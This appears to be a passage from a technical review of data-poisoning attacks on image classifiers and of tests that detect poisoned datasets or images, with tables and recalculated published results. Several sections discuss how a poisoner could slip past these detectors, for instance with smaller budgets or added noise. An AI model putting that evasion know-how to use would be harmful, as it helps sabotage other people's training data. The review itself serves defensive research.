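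Err-max is therefore probably a class-targeted poison like Fowl and colleagues'. There is some doubt about whether it is the same one, because the rebuilt poison left a ResNet-18 with 22.51% accuracy in Fu and colleagues' experiments, while Err-max left one with 7.19%, very close to the 7.25% that Fowl and colleagues reported. Differences in training routine could explain the gap between the rebuilt poison and Err-max, as they may explain similar gaps between other laboratories.

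The rebuilt poison also failed against very mild adversarial training, with perturbations of only 1/255, which raised the victim's accuracy from 22.51% to 92.16%. Clean data trained the same way gave 93.74%. The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and on 100 classes of ImageNet, where the poison lowered the victim's accuracy by less than two points. Fowl and colleagues may have obtained only 83.01% with adversarial training because they defended against larger perturbations than necessary. If a stronger version of the poison fails in the same way, a scraper whose test comes back positive could recover nearly all the lost accuracy without discarding any images.

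### Does a smaller budget hide the dataset?

Zhu and colleagues measured how the linear separability rate of poisoned CIFAR-10 changes with the budget, but only for three other poisons. Region-16 is the poison made of 16 coloured patches.

| Budget | Region-16 (%) | Error-minimizing (%) | Robust error-minimizing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 46.53 | 46.53 | 46.53 |
| 1/255 | 67.85 | 76.63 | 55.44 |
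| 2/255 | 89.06 | 93.15 | 61.29 |
| 4/255 | 98.32 | 99.87 | 69.03 |
| 6/255 | 99.65 | 99.97 | 74.62 |
| 8/255 | 99.87 | 99.99 | 78.49 |

A budget of 2/255 does not hide the first two poisons from the linear classifier, which detects the error-minimizing poison even at 1/255, where no colour value changes by more than one level. Robust error-minimizing noise stays under the threshold at budgets up to 4/255.

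The error-maximizing poison scores 82.48% at the full budget, only four points more than the robust noise. To estimate its score at 2/255, we can assume that it keeps the same share of its excess over clean data as one of the other poisons does. The robust noise keeps 46% of its excess, which would put the error-maximizing poison at

$$46.53+0.46\times(82.48-46.53)\approx 63\%$$

The error-minimizing poison keeps 87%, which would give about 78%. The 70% threshold lies between the two estimates, so the table doesn't show whether a linear classifier would detect an error-maximizing poison at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the classifier misses the poison even at 8/255.

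Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem that says how large a budget must be before a poison can make a dataset linearly separable. Let $\mu_1$ be the smallest average loss of a linear classifier on the clean data, and let $\mu_2$ be an upper limit on its loss on the poisoned data plus a measure of the size of its weights. If $\mu_1>\mu_2$, the largest perturbation must satisfy

$$\max_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\ge\frac{\mu_1}{2\mu_2(C-1)}$$

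For ten classes, the condition $\mu_1>\mu_2$ makes the right-hand side larger than 1/18, or about 14/255. But random patterns make CIFAR-10 separable at a budget of 8/255, so the condition can't hold there. The classifiers that separate these datasets presumably need large weights, which the theorem penalizes. The theorem therefore doesn't protect a poisoner who uses a small budget.

The brightness test is probably harder to escape by lowering the budget. It trains a ResNet-18, the same network as the usual victim, and measures how well it can predict labels from what remains of the images after the shift. To do as much damage as Self-Ensemble Protection does at 2/255, a poison must make the network rely on the perturbations. Such a network should also classify held-out poisoned images correctly, and shifting the brightness removes some of the competing content. The test should therefore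 easily detect an error-maximizing poison that still works at 2/255, and a poison too faint to detect would probably do little harm. Checking this would take only a few training runs, with the same class-targeted poison at 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255.

### Poisons that are not linearly separable

A poison can work without making the dataset linearly separable. Robust error-minimizing noise does not make the dataset separable at any budget in the table above, yet it leaves a ResNet-18 with 25.30% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues conclude that separability is sufficient for a poison to work but not necessary.

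AR, a poison made of autoregressive noise, is an even clearer case. Each value in the pattern depends on its neighbours through a rule that differs by class. On CIFAR-10 the poisoned images have a linear separability rate of 46.96%, almost the same as clean data, but the victim's accuracy falls to 17.18%. A linear classifier gives each position a fixed weight, so it cannot represent a relation between neighbouring values. A convolutional network can learn that relation with a single small filter. One hidden layer is enough to reveal the poison, since the two-layer network fits the AR dataset with 96.75% accuracy.

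Like AR, Err-max on CIFAR-100 has a linear score near that of clean data but a high two-layer score. Designing a poison to evade linear classifiers would therefore be of limited use to a poisoner, because a victim network has to be able to learn the poison, and a tester can switch to a slightly more capable network.

Across 18 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, the two-layer network misses only CP, which is aimed at networks that learn without labels and scores 56.87%. The brightness test with a shift of −0.5 misses only CUDA, which filters each class differently and scores 13.62%. A tester who flags a dataset when either test is positive would catch all 18. CUDA's score is far below the 49.08% for clean data, so an unusually low score can also be a warning.

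Liu and colleagues found that deep networks trained on unlearnable examples behave more like linear models than networks trained on clean data do, even when the poisoner used a deep model to craft the poison. Zhu and colleagues measured this by blending two images and comparing the network's output on the blend with the same blend of its outputs on the separate images. The mean squared difference was 0.0002 after training on a class-wise error-minimizing poison and 0.0189 after training on clean data. Neither group turned this measurement into a detector, and Zhu and colleagues' comparison covers only that one poison.

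### Clean datasets that look poisoned

At the 70% threshold, Zhu and colleagues report no false alarms in any version of the tests, but they tried only three clean datasets. If those three are a fair sample of the datasets people scrape, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

The rule would probably raise false alarms elsewhere. Yu, Zhang and colleagues' two-layer network reached 70.1% on clean CIFAR-10, a tenth of a point above the threshold, so the rule would have flagged the clean data as poisoned. Zhu and colleagues' network reached only 57.33% on the same data. The right threshold therefore depends on the network and how long the tester trains it, so each tester has to set one for their own training routine.

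Some clean datasets are also easy for a linear classifier. Such a classifier recognizes over 90% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection, so the rule would wrongly flag MNIST as poisoned. Photographs with natural shortcuts may cause the same problem. If a shop photographs its shoes on white and its bags on grey, a linear classifier can sort them by background even though nobody has altered the photographs.

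The linear test is also unreliable for large photographs. When a dataset has no more images than each image has colour values, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones. One hundred classes of ImageNet contain about 128,000 photographs, fewer than the 150,528 colour values in each photograph. Even the clean dataset is therefore linearly separable in principle, so the test cannot distinguish it from a poisoned one. The same problem arises with 3,000 images the size of those in CIFAR-10. This may also be why clean TinyImageNet has a higher linear score than clean CIFAR-10 despite having many more classes.

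A tester can reduce these errors by shrinking large photographs first, although that may remove part of the poison, or by measuring accuracy on held-out images. A tester could also compare the dataset with a heavily compressed copy. JPEG compression at quality 10 removes most of the error-maximizing poison but does much less damage to a clean dataset, so a much lower score for a simple network on the compressed copy would suggest poisoning. Neither group tried this comparison, and it would miss a coarse poison that survives compression.

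These tests are useful mainly to people who scrape data and have fewer than a hundred clean labelled images. Anyone with at least that many can train a network on the scraped data and measure its accuracy on the clean images.

### Mixtures of clean and poisoned images

Zhu and colleagues ran the brightness test, with a shift of −0.5, on CIFAR-10 with only part of the data poisoned.

| Share poisoned | Region-16 (%) | Error-minimizing (%) | Robust error-minimizing (%) |
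|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.98 | 97.85 | 99.10 |
| 80% | 87.15 | 85.06 | 86.71 |
| 60% | 78.77 | 73.66 | 73.06 |
| 40% | 70.53 | 71.59 | 60.92 |
| 20% | 57.90 | 70.73 | 51.52 |

All the poisons they tried are detectable when they make up at least 60% of the data. Error-maximizing poisons are missing again, but simple averaging gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that the network classifies every poisoned validation image correctly and 49% of the clean ones, as it does on a fully clean dataset. When a share $p$ of the data is poisoned, its accuracy is

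$$p+0.49\,(1-p)$$

The score predicted by the formula passes 70% when $p$ is about 0.41. Most of the measured scores are a little lower than predicted, so the real limit is probably closer to 0.5.

A saboteur gains little by hiding poisoned data among clean data. Fowl and colleagues' dilution experiment suggests that a poison diluted enough to escape detection no longer affects the model as a whole.

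A test that averages over the whole dataset may miss poison that protects only a few people. The 50 people protected in Fowl and colleagues' face experiment made up less than half a percent of the classes, so their photographs would hardly affect such an average, although the poison still worked for them. A scraper could look for them by calculating a simple network's accuracy separately for each person and picking out anyone it recognizes almost perfectly while doing poorly on everybody else. Published scores for whole datasets don't show how reliable this search would be.

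Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, try to separate poisoned images from clean ones in a mixed dataset. They observe that a network learns poisoned images first, so they train one on a random half of the data, stop early and test it on the other half. An image that the network gets wrong is probably clean, so they move it to a duplicate of its class, such as a second "dog" class for clean dogs.

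They then repeat the process with twice as many classes. More of the remaining clean images move from their original labels to the duplicates, which widens the gap between clean and poisoned images. Because some poisoned images also end up in the duplicates, one round is an attempt to retrieve them. They stop when fewer than 2% of the images change class in a round.

The results depend heavily on the poison. When 40% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, the average of the two error rates was 7.9% for the error-minimizing poison, 13.3% for its robust version and 41.5% for AR. Guessing would give 50%. When 20% was poisoned, the averages were 11.4%, 46.2% and 49.0%. TeCo, a detector designed for backdoor triggers, stayed close to 50% in all these cases.

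Yu, Zheng and colleagues did not test error-maximizing poisons, but their method may have difficulty with them, because victim models learn these poisons relatively slowly. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the highest accuracy a ResNet-18 reached at any epoch, over four learning rates, was 62.03% for Err-max and 65.70% for AR, against 40.80% for the error-minimizing poison. A network that reaches 62% on clean images has learned a good deal of real content before the poison dominates training. Stopping early would then not clearly separate poisoned images from clean ones. The filter also performed worst on AR, the poison closest to Err-max in peak accuracy.

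### Escaping the tests with augmentation or extra noise

The two-layer test does not work under strong random augmentation. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with random resizing, cropping, flipping, colour changes and conversion to grayscale. The network scored 27.41% on clean data, 27.28% on the error-minimizing poison and 27.27% on its robust version. It scored 35.20% on Region-16, still far below the threshold.

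The tester decides how to train the simple network and can leave out strong augmentation, so the poisoner can't rely on it to hide the poison. Augmentation would matter only if someone had randomly cropped and recoloured the images before the tester received them, which would also weaken the poison. When a victim trained on Err-max with the same strong augmentation, accuracy rose from 7.19% to 56.96%.

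Zhu and colleagues came closer to hiding an error-maximizing poison in another experiment, although they meant it as a defence. They adversarially trained a two-layer network on the poisoned data, then used PGD to add noise that is hard for this network to fit. With this noise added to Err-max, two of the tests scored 32.53% and 37.81%, well under 70%. The column headings name the two-layer and brightness tests, but these headings are probably wrong, because the scores for the original poison match the linear and two-layer results given elsewhere.

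The dataset was still harmful. With ordinary cropping and flipping, a ResNet-18 trained on it reached only 28.74% accuracy on clean images, compared with 14.23% without the added noise. A poisoner could add similar noise before releasing the images, and a tester who applied the 70% rule would accept the poisoned dataset.

The extra noise makes the images easier to tell from the originals, because it is added to a perturbation that already uses the full 8/255. Both scores are also lower than the 46.53% and 57.33% that the simple networks reach on clean CIFAR-10, which would alert a tester who knows what to expect. Zhu and colleagues don't report what the noise does to a clean dataset, so it is unclear how much of the remaining damage comes from the original poison. A poisoner would want a single perturbation within the usual budget that carries the wrong-class features and lets simple networks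 score about as well as they do on clean data.

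## Can a single poisoned image be recognized?

A single poisoned image is harder to recognize than a poisoned dataset, but a detector trained on examples of the same poison can do it. In the best published result, a detector called LightShed caught 99.98% of images altered by Nightshade without a false alarm. None of the studies discussed here measured how well such a detector works on an error-maximizing poison.

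Zhu and colleagues note that their tests judge whole datasets, not individual images. These tests detect a pattern that repeats across a class, which a single image cannot show. The error-maximizing perturbations on CIFAR-10 have an average ℓ2 norm of about 1.45, of which roughly 0.23 lies along a direction shared by the whole class. Clean CIFAR-10 photographs vary by about 0.25 along an average direction, so even a tester who knew the shared direction could mistake a slightly unusual photograph for a poisoned one. Clean and poisoned images probably overlap less than these figures suggest, because the poison is mostly fine detail, in which photographs vary less. But averaging over the 5,000 images of a class shrinks the natural variation by a factor of about 70, which makes the same shift obvious.

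Since the tester doesn't have the original image either, they need something else to compare with. This could be the predictions of a trained classifier, general knowledge of what photographs look like, or examples of the poison.

### Filtering the image and comparing predictions

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a detector for test-time attacks that relies on a trained classifier. A mild filter should hardly affect the classifier's prediction for an ordinary photograph, but may disrupt an adversarial perturbation. The detector therefore runs the classifier on the image and on several filtered copies, and computes

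$$\text{score}(x)=\max_s\,\lVert p(x)-p(s(x))\rVert_1$$

Here $p(x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities and $s$ is one of the filters. The score is 0 if no filter changes the probabilities and 2 if one of them changes the prediction completely. The tester sets a threshold that at most 5% of clean images exceed, and flags any image that scores above it.

For CIFAR-10, one filter reduces each colour from 256 levels to 32. Another replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 neighbourhood, and a third averages similar nearby patches. Xu and colleagues tested eleven attacks that did not take the detector into account. They report detection rates of 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 98% on MNIST, with about 5% false alarms.

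A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a large collection. If 1,000 of 100,000 scraped images are poisoned, a detector with these rates catches 850 of them but also flags 4,950 clean ones.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that stronger attacks get past the detector. They used the same classifiers, filters and thresholds on 100 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. One of their attacks, Carlini–Wagner, has a confidence setting that controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others. At a confidence of 10, the setting Xu and colleagues had tested, 32% of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded. Success rose to 78% at 30, 96% at 50 and 100% at 70.

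The stronger attacks also changed the images more. An iterated sign-gradient attack, similar to PGD, reached 100% success at a budget of 0.070, or about 18 levels out of 255. The usual poisoning budget is less than half that, at 8/255, and Sharma and Chen's tables do not include this attack's success rate there. They judged the distortion minimal from example images and did not test it on viewers.

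An error-maximizing poison may still resemble the attacks that evaded detection. The 250-step procedure keeps optimizing after the crafting model misclassifies the image, so it tends to produce confident errors. The Carlini–Wagner attack with 96% success had an average ℓ2 norm of 1.42, almost the same as the poison's. A smooth perturbation should be harder to detect, because a 2 × 2 median filter hardly changes a wave several pixels long. A perceptual limit might also help hide a poison, because patch averaging finds fewer close matches in textured areas and so removes less of the perturbation there.

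### Checking the label

A tester with a classifier trained on clean data can compare its prediction with the image's label, and the two should disagree on an error-maximizing poison. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiments, other networks misclassified 91.70% of the images in the 250-step poison. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 misclassifies 5.44% of clean test images. Flagging every disagreement should therefore catch about 92% of the poisoned images with about 5% false alarms. This estimate combines two separate experiments, but it suggests that the label check could do at least as well as feature squeezing.

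This check still works when the perturbation is smooth or less visible, as long as the image fools other networks. The 10-step poison fooled only 17.34% of them and would mostly escape detection, but it did far less damage. Error-minimizing poisons would also escape detection, because they make the correct label easier to predict.

Both tests may fail for a victim who has only poisoned data. A network trained on the poisoned data assigns nearly every poisoned image its given label, so the label check flags almost none of them. Feature squeezing also needs clean images to set its threshold. A public network that recognizes the same classes could replace the clean-trained classifier.

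The closest test of a feature-squeezing approach on unlearnable examples used TeCo, which measures how strong different distortions must be to change the prediction for an image. Yu, Zheng and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing. They suggest that it fails because an unlearnable perturbation, unlike a backdoor trigger, need not shift the prediction to another class. An error-maximizing perturbation does shift the prediction of a network trained on clean data, so TeCo might work better on it if the tester had such a network.

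### Pixel and frequency statistics

Some tests need no classifier because they look for pixel patterns that are rare in photographs. These include statistical, Fourier-spectrum and steganalysis tests, which researchers have used mainly against test-time attacks. None of the studies discussed here reports how often these tests detect error-maximizing poisons, so the size and shape of the perturbations are the only evidence of how well the tests might work.

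A simple statistical test measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. If a perturbation has a root-mean-square change of $r$ levels, and neighbouring changes have a correlation of $\rho$, it adds on average

$$2r^2(1-\rho)$$

to the squared difference between neighbours. The error-maximizing poison on CIFAR-10 has $r\approx6.7$. If neighbouring changes are unrelated, typical differences rise from almost nothing to 9.5 levels in an even sky, but only from 40 levels to 41 in gravel. The test therefore works best where a person would also notice the noise.

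A poison at 2/255 adds at most 2.8 levels in a flat area if the changes to neighbouring pixels are unrelated. A smooth wave that peaks at 8 levels and completes 3.5 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image in each direction adds about 2.7. Either could pass for ordinary camera noise. A perceptual limit also helps the poisoner because it moves the changes out of the flat areas that this test depends on.

A Fourier-spectrum test instead measures the energy at each frequency. The energy in a typical photograph falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a wave with 16 cycles across the picture has about 1/256 as much energy as one with a single cycle. Speckle has similar energy at all frequencies, so it stands out most at the highest ones. A smooth poison avoids those frequencies, but moving speckle from the sky to the gravel doesn't remove it from the spectrum of the whole image. If a perceptual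 limit permits larger changes in textured areas, it might even make the poison easier to detect with this test. The test also has to allow for differences in sharpness, camera noise and compression among clean photographs.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, examined how Glaze and Nightshade change the spectra of 21 digital illustrations and 21 renderings of three-dimensional models. They converted the pictures to grayscale, took the Fourier transform and subtracted each original's spectrum from that of its altered version. In the examples they present, the added energy follows the directions in which the picture already has strong detail, which could make it harder to notice in the altered image alone. The comparison needs the original, so it isn't a detector. Its results are also not fully consistent.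 For one picture of a cube, the two-dimensional maps show less low-frequency energy after protection, while the averaged curves show more.

Steganalysis looks for messages hidden in images, often by changing pixel values by a single level. One common approach predicts each pixel from its neighbours, counts how often each combination of prediction errors occurs, and trains a classifier on these counts to separate ordinary images from altered ones. The usual poison makes larger changes than these, so the approach looks promising even at low budgets. A smooth poison would leave weaker traces in the prediction errors, but the tester could add smooth poisons to the training examples. The tester needs clean images and a way to make poisoned copies of them, but not an image classifier trained on clean data.

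### Two peaks in the pixel noise

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* reports that poisons leave a statistical trace that looks distinctive when the poisoned image can be compared with the original. Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new word for an object from a few pictures. The researchers poisoned 50 pictures, five for each of ten objects. For all six poisons they tested, the distribution of changes to the colour values had two peaks, which JPEG compression at quality 25 merged into one.

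The researchers say the two peaks arise because attackers craft these poisons with an optimizer that can keep enlarging each change until it reaches the norm budget. The same reasoning applies to error-maximizing poisons, but the peaks should be weaker on the ImageNet subset, where a typical change is 4.1 of the permitted 8 levels, than on CIFAR-10, where it is 6.7.

The histogram shows the differences between the clean and poisoned versions, so it requires the clean image. In the poisoned photograph alone, the image's own variation usually hides the peaks, though a very even area might still reveal them. If a patch of sky has a brightness of 150, changes of plus and minus 8 levels produce clusters at 142 and 158. Two equal bell curves form separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so the patch's own standard deviation must be below 8 levels for both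 peaks to show. For a poison at 2/255, it must be below 2 levels.

A single peak after compression doesn't prove that the poison is gone, since the histogram also includes JPEG's own errors. In a larger test with one of the poisons, compression raised the similarity between the generated and real objects from 0.10 to 0.36, compared with 0.45 for clean pictures compressed the same way.

### Training a detector on examples of the poison

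Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the public availability of protection tools against them. They ran pictures through the tools to make training examples, then trained an autoencoder to ignore the picture and reconstruct the perturbation. For an unaltered picture, the reconstruction should be almost blank. The detector measures its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$$

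where $q_k$ is the share of the reconstruction that has value $k$. A blank reconstruction has an entropy of zero. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the picture and can subtract the reconstructed perturbation from it.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. Nightshade limits the LPIPS distance of its changes, so the result shows that a perceptual limit doesn't protect a poison from a detector trained on that poison. According to the researchers' website, LightShed looks for known poisoning techniques, so a new tool might escape detection until someone trains LightShed on its output.

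Martin and colleagues tested LightShed on 288 artificial mixtures. They took six kinds of noise, weakened each with 48 different masks and added each result to the same clean picture.

| Noise added to the picture | Flagged by LightShed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100 |
| Nightshade | 93.8 |
| Random Gaussian noise | 77.1 |
| Glaze | 50.0 |
| Gaussian noise, enlarged twofold | 41.7 |
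| Gaussian noise, enlarged fourfold | 0 |

The paper presents the Glaze and Nightshade rates as results for protected artworks, but a rate of 93.8% is impossible with the nine artworks it used. That rate matches 45 of the 48 masked mixtures. The paper also says that LightShed detected Glaze noise in nearly all cases, which contradicts the 50% in its table. These figures are therefore little evidence of how often LightShed detects Glaze on a real artwork.

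The experiment is more useful for showing what LightShed responds to. LightShed often flagged random noise that no protection tool had made, so it might also flag grainy photographs. It caught only 30.6% of mixtures with the faintest masks, compared with 72.2% at medium strength, which suggests a smaller budget makes detection harder. It never flagged the coarsest noise. Martin and colleagues attribute this to LightShed's training on Glaze and Nightshade, whose perturbations look different. Enlarging noise can also weaken it, so faintness may also have helped the coarsest noise escape detection.

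A tester could train a similar detector on error-maximizing poisons by attacking a public classifier and adding the perturbations to any clean photographs, which need not come from the suspect dataset. The detector might miss poisons crafted on a different network or with a smoother pattern, unless its training examples included such poisons.

### Picking poisoned images out of a mixture

Yu, Zheng and colleagues' iterative filter classifies each image as clean or poisoned, but only after training on a dataset that contains both. It doesn't need a model trained on clean data, and they report high accuracy for several poisons. However, their published error rates don't match the definitions they give for those rates.

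When 40% of CIFAR-10 carries the error-minimizing poison, for example, they give error rates of 0.1% and 15.6% and an accuracy of 88.9%. If the two rates were shares of the clean and poisoned images, accuracy would be at least 90.6%. The numbers do agree if 0.1% of the flagged images are clean and 15.6% of the unflagged images are poisoned. The flagged share $f$ of the dataset then satisfies

$$0.999f+0.156(1-f)=0.4$$

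This gives $f\approx0.29$, so the filter misses 28% of the poisoned images. The table gives the other CIFAR-10 results with the same correction. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of poisoned images caught and the second is the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Poison | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned | 60% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 18 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 97 / 6 | 100 / 9 |
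| Robust error-minimizing | 2 / 1 | 58 / 2 | 93 / 26 | 98 / 38 |
| LSP (coloured patches) | 7 / 3 | 52 / 1 | 94 / 6 | 98 / 13 |
| AR | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 98 / 82 |

The filter is much weaker on lightly poisoned data than the published rates suggest. When 20% of the images carry the error-minimizing poison, the average of its two error rates is about 41%, not the published 11.4%. After the same correction, the filter does much better on 100 classes of ImageNet, where it catches 94% of the poisoned images with 7% false alarms when 20% of the data is poisoned.

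The LSP results show that this method detects a coarse pattern when most of the data is poisoned. It would probably miss a smooth error-maximizing poison only if the network learned that poison slowly.

Detecting individual poisoned images also has limited benefit. Yu, Zheng and colleagues used a diffusion model to clean only the images that their filter flagged. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this raised the victim's average accuracy from 87.47% to 90.61%, whereas cleaning every image lowered it to 85.91%. With 60% poisoned, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, because the network had already learned most of what it needed from the clean images.

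The D-VAE purifier can also be used to separate poisoned images from clean ones in a mixed dataset. Its second decoder predicts a perturbation for every image, including clean ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues add these perturbations to the images and train a network on them. The network classifies the poisoned images accurately but does much worse on the clean ones, so the images it classifies correctly are identified as poisoned. They report almost 100% recall on partly poisoned CIFAR-10, meaning that the method caught nearly every poisoned image. But recall doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image would also have 100% recall.
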